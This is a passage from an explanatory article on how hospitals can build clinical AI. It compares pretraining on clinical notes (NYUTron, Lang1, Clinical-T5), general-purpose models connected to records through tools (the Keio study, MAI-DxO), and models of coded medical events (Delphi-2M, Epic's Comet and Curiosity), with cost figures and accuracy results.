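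Continued pretraining normally keeps the old model's vocabulary, which may split clinical terms into many fragments. Lehman and colleagues found that representing the same notes takes about 12% more tokens with T5's general vocabulary than with one built from MIMIC. Continued pretraining also requires a careful choice of learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. The model can lose what it learned earlier if the rate is too high, or learn little from the notes if it is too low.

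The researchers compared two 220-million-parameter models, and the one trained from scratch beat the one that started from T5 by several points on some measures. But the model trained from scratch processed 40 billion clinical tokens and the other only 13 billion, and the researchers suspect that they raised the learning rate too slowly for the T5-based model. The result shows that training from scratch can work with a fairly small collection of notes, but not that a hospital should prefer it on the same budget.

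Lang1's developers also trained from scratch, but they used the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2 and so gave up the benefit of clinical tokens. Jiang and colleagues report that continuing to train an open model is cheaper than starting from scratch and brings faster improvement at first, but that the improvement levels off earlier. How much the open model's earlier training helps depends on the task.

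### Using the same notes twenty times

MIMIC's notes contain about 2 billion tokens, so Lehman and colleagues had to run them through the model about 20 times to train for 40 billion. (The download page gives 28 passes, which doesn't fit the token count in the paper.) If different words are missing on each pass, the model gets a new prediction task from the same sentence, such as filling in "HFrEF" on one pass and "diuresis" on the next. But repetition adds no patients, so a rare disease stays just as rare in the training data.

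Research on general language models suggests that repeating training data a few times does little harm. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained on four passes through 44 billion tokens. Its final loss was 0.5% higher than that of a model trained on one pass through 178 billion. More passes brought meaningful gains up to about the sixteenth, after which the benefit shrank very quickly.

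*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) reports that the cost of repetition, compared with training on fresh text, depends on a single quantity:

z = (R − 1) × N ÷ U

Here R is the number of passes, N the number of parameters and U the number of unique tokens. Repetition hurts larger models more, but having more unique tokens reduces the loss. The value of z is about 2 for Lehman's smaller model and about 7 for the 770-million-parameter version. It is only about 0.3 for the largest GatorTron, because its training consisted of seven passes through some 170 billion tokens.

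These figures suggest that the larger Clinical-T5 would have gained the most from more notes, but they may not apply exactly to models that learn by filling gaps in text. BioClinRoBERTa, an encoder trained on biomedical papers and MIMIC-III, went through its clinical text about 80 times and still scored best on most of Lehman's tests.

### NYUTron

NYUTron's developers used more varied text than MIMIC contains and a much smaller model than GatorTron. They trained a 109-million-parameter encoder on 7.25 million notes from 387,144 patients, which took three weeks on 24 processors. They then fine-tuned a separate copy for each of five tasks, and each run took about six hours on eight processors.

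The results below are retrospective. Jiang and colleagues already knew the outcomes, but they tested each copy of the model on notes from a later period than its fine-tuning data.

| Task | Note used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | Discharge note | 0.799 |
| Death during the stay | Admission note | 0.949 |
| Burden of chronic illness | Admission note | 0.894 |
| Length of stay, in four ranges | Admission note | 0.787 |
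| Denial of the insurance claim | Admission note | 0.872 |

On the four tasks other than chronic illness, NYUTron scored 0.05 to 0.15 higher than models that used conventional structured entries. In the chronic illness task, NYUTron fills in a standard score rather than making a forecast. Staff normally calculate this score from diagnosis codes, which were missing for 22% of stays.

The mortality result is impressive, but only about 2% of patients in NYU's later version of the data died during their stay. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for readmission, if the threshold were set to catch 80% of the deaths, four of every five flagged patients would survive their stay.

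Pretraining on notes reduced the number of labelled examples that NYUTron needed. It reached an AUROC of about 0.75 for predicting readmission with 10,000 labelled discharge notes, while the same kind of model without pretraining needed 100,000. This reduction helps most with tasks where a doctor has to label every example by hand. It matters less for readmission, because a hospital's computer can label old discharges automatically by checking which patients came back.

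Pretraining on another institution's notes worked about as well. A model pretrained on University of Florida notes did slightly worse than NYUTron when both had 1,000 labelled examples from NYU, but with the full set of examples it scored 0.801 to NYUTron's 0.799. This is good evidence for training on clinical notes, but it weakens the argument that every hospital needs to pretrain on its own notes.

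### Lang1

The NYU group developed Lang1 in response to the much larger general-purpose models that had appeared since NYUTron. The group collected 180 million notes from 11.7 million patients, written between 2003 and 2023. It mixed the resulting 80 billion tokens with web text to train decoders of three sizes.

The main version has 1 billion parameters and processed 314.5 billion tokens. If half of those tokens were clinical, as the equal sampling suggests, the model went through the notes about twice, far fewer times than Lehman's models went through MIMIC. Training took 64 of Nvidia's H100 processors about 30 days and would cost about $180,000 at cloud prices. Jiang and colleagues compare this cost to that of a routine computer upgrade at a large health system. But the figure covers only one run. They trained seven versions, and a hospital would also have to pay people to prepare the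 notes and fix failed runs.

To fine-tune Lang1, they turned each labelled note into a multiple-choice question. After the invented patient's discharge note, for example, the text would ask whether she will be readmitted and offer "A. Yes" and "B. No". The model learns to produce the correct letter. At test time, the software takes the model's raw score for each letter and converts the scores into probabilities. If A scores 0.4 and B scores 1.6, the estimated risk of readmission is:

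e^0.4 ÷ (e^0.4 + e^1.6) = 0.23

The length-of-stay task has four options, from "0 to 2 days" to "more than 5 days". Because every task has the same form, the researchers could mix all five in one training run. The resulting model came within 0.01 AUROC of the separate models on every task.

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned on only the first 512 tokens of each note, to match NYUTron. The discharge notes average about 1,000 words, so this limit excluded most of the text, including any follow-up plan near the end. They tested whether the limit mattered by giving models the full notes without fine-tuning, and found no significant difference. This is weak evidence, because most models without fine-tuning were not much better than chance on most of these tasks. Longer inputs might well help a fine-tuned model.

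### Why pretraining was not enough

Before fine-tuning, as noted earlier, Lang1 could barely predict hospital outcomes, however long its pretraining had run. This was true of both the 1-billion and the 7-billion-parameter versions. The first version of the paper by Jiang and colleagues, from November 2025, gives these AUROCs for the 1-billion-parameter model:

| Task | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on readmission only | Fine-tuned on all five tasks |
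|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Death during the stay | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Length of stay | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Burden of chronic illness | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Insurance denial | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.88 |

The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained model on general instructions and conversations, with no hospital outcomes, to test whether it had useful knowledge but didn't know how to answer a multiple-choice question. Its predictions did not improve. They conclude that a model has to learn the link between notes and outcomes from labelled examples.

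Pretraining a model to predict the next word of a discharge note teaches it what doctors tend to write next, which is different from what happens to the patient after going home. If the patient returns to the hospital, the evidence is usually in another note written weeks later.

In the abstract for a 2025 talk, Jiang and colleagues offered another explanation, that the internet lacks the specialised knowledge these tasks require. That could explain why general-purpose models do badly, but it can't be the whole explanation for Lang1, which was trained on plenty of hospital text.

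The finding may also depend on the model's size and on the task. DeepSeek R1, a general-purpose model with 671 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.942 for predicting mortality without fine-tuning on NYU's data. Jiang and colleagues suggest that published case reports describe the signs of approaching death well enough for a model to learn them from the web. Case reports don't cover insurance denials, so a model may be less able to learn to predict those from the web.

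Even with fine-tuning on all 362,259 labelled discharge notes, the model pretrained on notes scored 0.047 higher at predicting readmission than one that started from random weights. For a hospital with a limited budget, this suggests collecting good labels first and paying for pretraining only if the remaining gain is worth the cost.

### Cost and control

Lehman and colleagues also argue that small models save money over time. Training a model with P parameters on T tokens takes about 6 × P × T arithmetic operations, and using it to process T tokens takes about 2 × P × T. They compared their 770-million-parameter Clinical-T5 with a general T5 model of 3 billion parameters that performed about as well. Training the clinical model took 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, but it then uses about 4.5 billion fewer operations per token than the general model. After about 40 billion tokens, the savings equal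 the operations used to train it.

The University of Florida's hospitals produce about 15 billion tokens a year. If this model processed every note once for a single task, it would take more than two and a half years to save as much computing as its training used. Using it for several tasks would shorten that time. But the training cost only about $1,800, so the computing saved over that period is worth roughly the same, which is probably less than a week of an engineer's time would cost.

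The stronger practical argument is that a hospital can run a small model on equipment it can afford to own. Lehman and Johnson report that their smaller models fit on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory, even during fine-tuning. It is less clear how much accuracy a hospital loses by choosing a small model. Increasing GatorTron from 345 million to 8.9 billion parameters improved its results on all five kinds of task, most of all on inference and question answering, but the 7-billion-parameter version of Lang1 was barely better than the 1-billion-parameter version. The two groups tested different tasks, and answering a question about a long note may need a larger model than estimating whether a patient will be readmitted.

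Running a model in-house also keeps identifiable notes away from outside companies. In 2022, OpenAI stored users' inputs for training, and researchers could not send it MIMIC notes without breaking their data agreement. Jiang and colleagues want hospitals to stop "renting intelligence" and own models that they can inspect and adapt. But a hospital can get the same privacy without training a model on notes, by downloading a general-purpose model such as Llama and running it on its own computers, as the NYU group did for its comparisons.

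For hospitals that lack the computing power to pretrain a model, the NYUTron paper recommends taking one pretrained on clinical notes elsewhere and fine-tuning it locally. Other institutions can obtain NYUTron through NYU Langone's *Consortium for Operational Medical AI*. Oermann, quoted in Healthcare IT News' *NYU Langone Health LLM can predict hospital readmissions*, said that a hospital could do the fine-tuning with a small sample of its own data on rented cloud processors, which he called "within reach of almost everyone in healthcare". This approach would save a hospital most of the cost of pretraining, but the hospital would have to send some of its notes to a cloud company.

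## The case for using general-purpose models instead

A hospital could also skip pretraining and fine-tuning, connect a general-purpose model to its records and ask it questions. Supporters argue that technology companies have already paid for the expensive training, and that any model a hospital trains will soon be out of date.

### What a hospital would gain

General-purpose models improve quickly at no cost to the hospital. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) compared several of them on the same 304 difficult diagnostic cases. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, solved 49.3% of the cases, and its o3, released less than a year later, solved 78.6%. A hospital that had built its software around GPT-4o could have switched to o3 with little work, whereas NYU would have to train a new version of Lang1.

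General-purpose models can also do new tasks without labelled examples. If infection specialists wanted NYUTron to count the days a patient had been on an antibiotic, someone would have to collect labelled notes and train another copy. With a general-purpose model, a doctor can type the question. These models can also read far more of a patient's chart. NYU's fine-tuned models used the first 512 tokens of one note, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 accepts about a million tokens, enough for several hundred discharge notes.

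With a general-purpose model, the hospital pays for each use instead of for a training run. At an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, processing a year of the University of Florida's notes (15 billion tokens) once would cost $30,000. If clinicians asked 1,000 questions a day, each with 100,000 tokens of chart, the hospital would pay $73,000 a year. After about two and a half years, the total would equal the $180,000 cost of Lang1's main training run.

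### Three ways to connect a model to a record

The simplest method is to put the chart in the model's context window, the text it can process at once. For the invented heart failure patient, software would copy all her notes and test results into the prompt, followed by a question such as "Who will help her after discharge?" Because the prompt includes the whole chart, nobody has to predict which details, such as "Lives alone", will matter.

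A very long patient chart may not fit in a model's input, and even when it does, the extra text may not help. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit* compared four models on the same patients, using data from the first 24 hours and then the complete record. The table shows how often each model's first-choice diagnosis was right.

| Model | First 24 hours | Complete record |
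|---|---|---|
| Qiyuan 3.0.1 (built for critical care) | 68.5% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.7% | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68.5% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.2% | 51.6% |

None of the declines was statistically significant, so they are weak evidence that a longer chart makes a model's diagnoses worse. But they also don't support the idea that a model diagnoses better when it has the full chart.

Retrieval sends the model only selected passages. Software splits the notes into short pieces, and a separate model turns each piece into a list of numbers, so that pieces with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the question in the same way and puts the closest pieces into the prompt. A question about help after discharge could bring up "Lives alone" even though the two share no words. Laboratory values are harder to retrieve this way. Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) point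 out in *EHR-MCP* that these lists often fail to preserve a number's size or unit, so a search may not distinguish a creatinine of 1.9 from one of 1.2. If the search misses an important passage, nothing in the prompt indicates that it exists.

The last method is to let the model query the hospital's database through tools. A tool is a small program that does one job, such as fetching a patient's laboratory results between two dates. The model receives a list of tools and the inputs each one needs. To get a creatinine result, it writes a request containing the patient's number and the dates. The tool runs the query and returns the result as text, and the model either answers the question or makes another request. Many developers now write tools to a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced. The standard makes it easier to replace the model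 without rewriting the tools.

There are also standards for getting data out of the record. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes COMPOSER-LLM, a sepsis warning system that uses two of them, FHIR and HL7v2, to obtain data in real time. A language model processes the notes, and the system combines the results with structured entries. Its developers caution that notes may be incomplete when the system needs them, a problem that better access can't solve.

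### The Keio University Hospital system

Masayoshi and colleagues built their tools at Keio University Hospital in Tokyo. They argue that most studies of medical language models give the model the relevant facts, and that a model saves a doctor little time if the doctor has to gather those facts by hand. They therefore tested whether GPT-4.1 could find the facts itself.

The hospital copies its records into a separate database every 24 hours, and the tools query this copy. The researchers chose eight patients whose cases the infection control team had discussed in 2024. All had received the antibiotic vancomycin for a bloodstream infection with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many common antibiotics. Physicians worked out the correct answers by hand, and the researchers ran each question ten times.

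| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Find the latest body weight | All correct |
| List the antibiotics given on a certain day | All correct |
| List blood cultures and the bacteria found | Bacteria all correct; one patient's list included samples that were not blood |
| Find the most recent white blood cell count | Wrong in 5 of 10 runs for one patient |
| Calculate creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function | Errors for one patient |
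| Count the days of vancomycin after blood cultures became negative | Wrong in all 10 runs for some patients |

The abstract reports near-perfect accuracy on all but two tasks but doesn't name the two. They are probably the last two in the table, which require several steps, because the paper's conclusion attributes the near-perfect results to the simple tasks. Counting the days of vancomycin was clearly the hardest task. The model had to find the first negative culture and the last dose, then count the days between them. The English version of the question may have added to the difficulty, because it left out the Japanese version's explanation that a day counts as negative only if every sample taken that day was negative.

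The creatinine clearance task had fewer errors, but one of them could have been dangerous. Doctors use this measure to set the dose of many drugs, and the usual formula is:

(140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL), multiplied by 0.85 for a woman

If the invented patient weighed 70 kg, her creatinine on day 1 would give a clearance of 30 mL per minute, and her creatinine on day 5 would give 48. A tool does the arithmetic, so the model mainly has to find the right test result. In one run, GPT-4.1 requested a patient's results only for a day without a blood test. It should then have requested earlier days, but it answered 21.5, a number the researchers had put in the prompt to show the answer format. The correct figure, which the model found in another run, was 113.6. A doctor who trusted the first answer would have thought the patient's kidneys were failing and might have given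 far too little vancomycin.

The white blood cell error was safer than the answer of 21.5, which looks like a real result. GPT-4.1 requested almost four months of results, which came to 2,513 records and exceeded the tool's limit of 1,000. It replied that the period was too long, and a doctor can see that this answer is useless.

GPT-4.1 picked the right tool every time, in English and Japanese, without training on Keio's records. This is encouraging, but eight patients with the same infection at one hospital are too few to estimate an error rate. The researchers also had to supply each patient's age and sex for the kidney calculation, because access restrictions kept the tools from retrieving them.

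The study's tools retrieved weights, laboratory results, cultures and drug records but no clinicians' notes, so the study did not test Lehman and colleagues' claim that general-purpose models handle clinical prose badly. Programmers also had to find each kind of data in the hospital's systems and write a query for it. Jiang and colleagues blame much of this same work for the "last-mile problem", and NYUTron avoids that work by using a note. However, a hospital can reuse the tools for other projects.

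### Exam scores and simulated patients

The most impressive results for AI in medicine come from tests of knowledge and diagnosis. MedQA, which has long been a standard test, uses multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reported on 8 September that the model, Darwin, had scored 100%.

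Darwin is not a general-purpose model, because it comes from OpenEvidence, a company that makes AI products for clinicians. Its score suggests that a hospital can obtain medical knowledge without training a model, but not that a general-purpose model is good enough. The score also doesn't show that Darwin can interpret a chart, because an exam question gives the relevant facts in a short paragraph and always lists the right answer among the options. GatorTron's results show that exam scores can be a poor guide to how well a model interprets notes.

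Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, is quoted in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) as saying, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." His team's system, MAI-DxO, so has to ask for the facts. The team published its results in *Science* on 22 October 2026, and the preprint by Nori and colleagues explains how the simulation works.

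Each of the 304 cases comes from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and opens with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI system can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full published case and reveals only what the doctor or AI system asks for. Another model grades the final diagnosis using criteria that physicians wrote.

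MAI-DxO is a set of instructions for an existing model, not a newly trained model. The model plays five doctors who discuss the case. One ranks the likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks the others' work. In the preprint, these instructions raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points.

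In the *Science* study, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the journal's cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On a set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. The physicians worked alone, though a hospital would normally bring in specialists for cases as hard as the journal's.

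These results are strong evidence that a general-purpose model can reason about a patient and decide what to find out next without being trained on hospital records. They are much weaker evidence that it can use a real chart, because the Gatekeeper finds the information for it. If the player asks whether the patient has travelled, the Gatekeeper replies with the relevant fact. In a real record, that fact might be in a nurse's note from an earlier admission, and a later note might contradict it.

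The simulation also has no missing results. When a player orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the Gatekeeper generates a plausible fictional finding. Nori and colleagues had a good reason for this, since a reply of "not available" would hint that the player was on the wrong track. But it means the simulation can't test how models handle missing results, the situation in which GPT-4.1 gave a false kidney result at Keio.

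A study of real emergency patients comes closer to hospital work. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), an earlier version of a paper that appeared in *Science* in April 2026, compared an AI model with experienced physicians on randomly selected patients at a Boston hospital. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) identifies the hospital as Beth Israel Deaconess, the source of the MIMIC records. The model and the physicians diagnosed each patient on arrival, after a doctor's first evaluation, and on admission. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for the physicians.

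This is better evidence than a published case or an exam, because the information came from ordinary care. But hospitals also want models for tasks other than diagnosis, and success at diagnosis may not carry over to them. Without fine-tuning, most general-purpose models were little better than chance at predicting readmissions or insurance denials on NYU's data.

Microsoft also plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. EconoTimes reports no start date. The study should show how well the system questions real patients, a different skill from finding facts in their charts.

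### Privacy and changing versions

Using a commercial model normally means sending patient data to an outside company. Keio sent its data to Microsoft's cloud through an encrypted connection, under a contract that forbade using the data to train models. Such a contract gives real protection, but the hospital still has to trust the company to follow it.

Supporters can reply that a hospital can run a downloaded model itself, as the NYU group did for its comparisons. The hospital need not lose much accuracy by doing so. DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3-32B are open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights, and DeepSeek did slightly better than GPT-5.1 on the intensive care patients' first 24 hours of data.

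DeepSeek V3.1 is difficult to run because it needs so much memory. Its 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, more than the combined memory of eight Nvidia H100 processors with 80 gigabytes each. Qwen3-32B would need only about 32 gigabytes at the same precision, but it was the least accurate of the four models. A large health system could afford to run the bigger model, while a small hospital might have to either accept less accurate answers or rely on an outside company.

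Companies also update commercial models and retire old versions, so the model a hospital uses changes over time. Newer versions sometimes help. Keio's tools occasionally returned more text than GPT-4 could take, and moving to GPT-4.1 eased the problem. But a newer model can also behave differently in ways the hospital didn't ask for. In tests by Nori and colleagues, o3 was far more accurate than GPT-4o, but its diagnostic work-ups cost an average of $7,850 per case, compared with $2,745 for GPT-4o.

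A hospital can avoid unexpected changes by continuing to use the same downloaded model, but it then gives up the rapid improvement that made general-purpose models attractive. A better solution is to test each new model on a fixed set of questions with known answers before switching to it. Keio's physicians prepared answers for 46 combinations of patient and task, so software can now rerun that test whenever a new version appears. The hospital would still need doctors to label some data, but to test the model rather than train it.

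## The case for models of coded medical events pooled across hospitals

Researchers at Epic and Microsoft, along with several academic groups, prefer to train medical models on patient timelines rather than on doctors' prose or web text. A timeline is the dated sequence of a patient's visits, diagnoses, drug orders and test results, which hospitals already store as codes.

### Why model the timeline

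A timeline of coded events contains the outcomes that hospitals want to predict. If a patient comes back three weeks after discharge, the new admission appears later in the same sequence. A model that learns to predict each next entry therefore also learns which patients tend to return, without anyone labeling examples. A discharge note, by contrast, ends before the patient goes home, which may be why Lang1 needed fine-tuning to predict readmission.

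Codes are also easier to pool than prose. Doctors at one hospital may misread another's abbreviations, but the code I50.23 stands for the same kind of heart failure across the United States, even if hospitals differ in how readily they bill for it. Pooling also fills gaps in patients' histories. MIMIC may not show that a patient who left its Boston hospital was later admitted to a different one. *Zero Shot Health Trajectory Prediction Using Transformer* (Renc, Jia and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this gap may have limited its readmission predictions. In the Cosmos data behind Epic's first models, about 42% of patients had records from more than one organisation.

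Coded histories are also short. The average patient in Curiosity's data has 1,685 tokens, about as long as one long discharge note, so the model can often process years of care at once.

Models of coded events leave out anything that has no code. The invented heart failure patient's timeline would include her aspirin but not the fact that she lives alone, which may matter more to whether she copes at home. Epic's researchers think codes are the better place to start, but they list clinical notes among the data they would like to add.

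### The early event models

| Model | Year | Patients in the data | How it makes a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLMBR | 2021 | 3.4 million | Summarises the history for a second, fine-tuned model |
| MOTOR | 2023 | 55 million | Estimates the time until an event, after fine-tuning |
| ETHOS | 2024 | More than 200,000 | Simulates futures |
| Delphi-2M | 2025 | About 500,000 | Estimates a rate for each disease |
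| Comet | 2025 | 118 million | Simulates futures |
| Curiosity-0826-4B | 2026 | 191 million | Simulates futures |

CLMBR learned to predict the next code in a patient's record. Its developers then fed its internal summary of each history, a list of numbers, into simpler models they trained on labelled outcomes. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* reports that this helped most when labels were scarce. MOTOR learned to predict the time until various events, not just which came next.

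*FoMoH* (2025) compared several models pretrained on coded medical events, using MIMIC-IV as the test data. With many labelled patients, MOTOR had an average AUROC of 0.79, against 0.76 for the best model without this pretraining. With few labelled patients the gap was wider, at 0.70 against 0.65. MOTOR ranked patients better here too, but its probabilities were less reliable, with a calibration error of 0.11 against 0.06.

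The first Foresight, the London model, could already generate a patient's next events. ETHOS, developed mainly at Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard, went further by making all its predictions from simulated futures, with no labels or fine-tuning. Renc and colleagues trained it on 90% of MIMIC-IV's patients and tested it on the rest. Its AUROC was 0.921 for death in hospital (over 43,309 admissions) and 0.749 for readmission. Another group had reported 0.791 for readmission, but studies of MIMIC often select patients differently, so their results are only loosely comparable.

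The researchers deliberately left errors in the data, including discharge dates earlier than admission dates. They argue that cleaning a very large collection by hand is impractical and can introduce new errors. Nobody could check the pooled records of hundreds of health systems line by line.

### Delphi-2M

Delphi-2M provides the best evidence that an event model can work in another country. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. They trained it on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that recruited middle-aged volunteers and linked them to their medical records. The model has 2.2 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

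Delphi-2M's records are also sparse. They give the age at which each person first received each of 1,256 diagnoses, the age at death, and some facts about sex, weight, smoking and drinking, but no drugs or test results. Because the records leave out repeat diagnoses, the model cannot predict a second heart attack or a readmission.

The researchers changed the standard GPT design in two main ways. A GPT model normally tracks each token's position in the sequence, whereas Delphi-2M tracks the person's age. It also predicts when the next event will happen as well as what it will be. For every disease, and for death, it produces a daily rate, λ. Two formulas turn the rates into predictions:

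chance that the next event is disease j = λⱼ ÷ sum of all the rates

chance of disease j within a year = 1 − e^(−365.25 × λⱼ)

If a man's daily rate for stroke is 0.0001, his chance of a stroke within a year is 3.6%. This calculation assumes that the rate stays constant, which is reasonable over short periods but not over decades. The researchers therefore scattered "no event" tokens through each history, one every five years on average, so that the model could update a healthy person's rates as he aged.

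Delphi-2M's average AUROC across diseases was 0.76 for its most up-to-date predictions and 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead. Both figures come from comparing people of the same sex and similar age, which makes the test harder because a model cannot raise its score just by predicting more heart attacks in older people.

For the Danish test, the researchers applied the model, without retraining, to 1.93 million people aged 50 to 80. They gave it diagnoses recorded up to the start of 2016 and compared its predictions with new diagnoses in 2017. The average AUROC was 0.67, against 0.69 in a similar test on UK Biobank. The drop is small, and may be partly because the Danish registries lack data on weight, smoking and drinking. This is good evidence that patterns in coded diagnoses carry over between health systems, although both scores are modest.

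Diagnoses alone also have limits as predictors. A single blood test, HbA1c, predicted diabetes better than Delphi-2M did. In simulations starting at age 60, 17% of the diagnoses Delphi-2M generated for the first year were correct, compared with 12 to 13% for predictions based only on age and sex.

Delphi-2M also learned patterns that came from how UK Biobank gathered its data. Some participants had no linked hospital records, which were the source of 93% of septicaemia diagnoses. The model predicted an eightfold higher rate of septicaemia for people with any other hospital diagnosis. Some of them were sicker, but the difference also arose because septicaemia is seldom recorded for people without hospital records. Pooled data could have the same problem where hospitals contribute different kinds of information.

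Shmatko and colleagues also used Delphi-2M to generate artificial life histories and trained a second model only on these. Its average AUROC was 0.74, about three percentage points below the original's. Researchers could perhaps share such histories more freely than real ones, if the first model has not memorised its training records.

### How Epic's models encode a patient

Epic's models take in far more detail than Delphi-2M. The table shows how the 2026 version, Curiosity-0826-4B, would represent parts of the invented patient's hospital stay.

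| What happened | Tokens the model receives |
|---|---|
| Admission | start of inpatient stay; department; shortness of breath |
| Heart failure, code I50.23 | I50; 23 |
| Kidney injury, code N17.9 | N17; 9 |
| Nurse takes a blood sample | creatinine |
| 40 minutes pass | 15 minutes to 1 hour |
| Result arrives, 1.9 mg/dL | creatinine; range of the value |
| Doctor orders aspirin, code B01AC06 | B01; AC; 06; route and form; dose and strength; frequency and quantity |
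| Discharge | end of inpatient stay |

Aspirin's code, B01AC06, comes from an international drug classification that runs from the general to the specific. B01 covers drugs that prevent blood clots, AC narrows this to drugs that stop platelets clumping, and 06 is aspirin. Each part is a separate token, so the code for clopidogrel, a similar drug, differs only in its last token (B01AC04). What the model learns about one drug can therefore help it with the other. Comet, Epic's 2025 model family, needed only 289 tokens to cover its drugs. A model can combine tokens into a code that doesn't exist, but the largest Comet model did this in fewer than one in 10,000 of the drug orders it generated.

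Comet received only the drug's identity. The last three tokens in the aspirin row, new in 2026, let Curiosity distinguish a daily low-dose tablet from a single large dose.

Both models represent gaps in time with 13 tokens, an idea taken from ETHOS. Each token stands for a range, the shortest a few minutes long, and the software repeats the six-month token for longer gaps. A gap of 1.4 years becomes three six-month tokens. To date events in a simulated future, Comet's software converts each range to its geometric midpoint. For a gap of three to six months, the midpoint is √(3 × 6), or 4.2 months, so the date of a simulated event can easily be off by several weeks.

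Comet divided the results of each laboratory test into ten buckets with equal numbers of results. This gives fine detail around the average, where small differences seldom matter, and very little at the extremes. For example, the highest tenth of creatinine results all received the same token, whether the patient's kidneys were somewhat impaired or failing.

Curiosity sorts results into 30 buckets. The lowest and highest hold 0.1% of results each, and the other 28 are equally wide on the scale of a bell curve. The buckets nearest the middle still hold almost 9% of results each, so detail there has barely changed, but the top tenth now spans about nine buckets instead of one.

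Comet placed each laboratory result at the time staff took the sample. If the laboratory took days to process it, the timeline would show the value before any doctor knew it, and a prediction made in between would benefit from a result that was not yet available, a problem called information leakage. Curiosity receives a marker when staff take the sample and the value only when the laboratory reports it. The marker is also useful, because a doctor who orders a test usually suspects something.

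Epic hasn't fully solved a similar problem with diagnoses. Cosmos records the date of a diagnosis but not the time, so Comet's developers placed each diagnosis at the start of the visit, even if the doctor made it at the end. For many predictions, they therefore ended the model's input just before the diagnoses.

When a Comet timeline stopped, the patient might have died, moved away or stayed well. Curiosity has a token for a recorded death, often followed by the cause. If no death is recorded, the software adds six-month tokens until the end of the data. These tokens show that nothing more appeared in the record, but not that the patient was still alive.

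### From the next event to a simulated future

Given a history, an event model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The most probable token is often wrong, although taking it each time would be the simplest method. In *Zero-shot medical event prediction using a generative pretrained transformer*, a model's top choice had an average precision of 0.614. If each guess independently had a 61% chance of being right, fewer than one in 100 runs of ten guesses would be entirely correct.

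The software instead draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the history and repeats the process. After a heart failure admission, one run might lead to a clinic visit and a new prescription, and another to a second admission within two weeks. The software then turns many such futures into a risk:

risk = futures with the event by the deadline ÷ (futures with the event by the deadline + futures that reach the deadline without it)

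Suppose 6 of 20 simulated futures contain an admission. The estimate is 30%, and its standard error, the typical size of the random error, is:

√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 20) = 0.102, or about 10 percentage points

A second set of 20 futures could easily give 20% or 40%. *Exploring Scaling Laws for EHR Foundation Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 20 futures per patient to estimate the risks of death and readmission. With 100 futures, the standard error of a 30% estimate is √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 100) = 0.046, or a little under 5 points. Halving the error takes four times as many simulations and four times as much computing.

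Estimating the risk of a rare event takes many more simulated futures. If the model gives a patient a 0.5% chance of developing dementia, a set of 60 futures will include no dementia about three-quarters of the time. The software then reports a risk of zero and cannot rank this patient above someone with almost no risk. In Epic's tests, accuracy on many tasks levelled off at around 64 futures, but predictions of new diseases were especially sensitive to the number of futures.

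Some futures stop before the deadline because the software limits how many tokens the model may generate. Suppose that of 80 futures, 12 contain a readmission, 58 pass day 30 without one and 10 stop too early. The formula drops those 10 and gives 12 ÷ 70, or 17%. The true share could be from 15% to 28%, depending on how those 10 would have ended. Futures with many medical events are the most likely to run out of tokens, so the dropped futures are mainly those of the sickest patients. Curiosity's developers reduce the number of dropped futures by letting the model continue unfinished ones.

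Running more simulations cannot correct errors in the model itself, so Stanford HAI describes these models as simulators, not predictors. It says they are about as developed as language models were between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

Epic's researchers see an advantage in letting clinicians read individual simulated futures and see how the model arrives at an outcome. Zheng (2026), in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, objects that doctors reason from similar patients whose outcomes they know, while event models give them a probability. Simulated futures don't meet this objection, because they never happened to anyone. Zheng would have the model return a group of comparable real patients and their outcomes. The objection is to the models' output, and pooling would help address it, because a large shared database would make such groups much easier to find for patients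 with unusual combinations of illnesses.

### What more patients and larger models add

With a fixed amount of computing, developers can train a small model on many tokens or a large one on few. A model that is too small can't learn enough, while one that is too large sees too little data. To find the best size, researchers train models of several sizes with the same amount of computing and compare their losses. They repeat this with other amounts and fit a curve, called a scaling law, to predict the best size for a much larger run.

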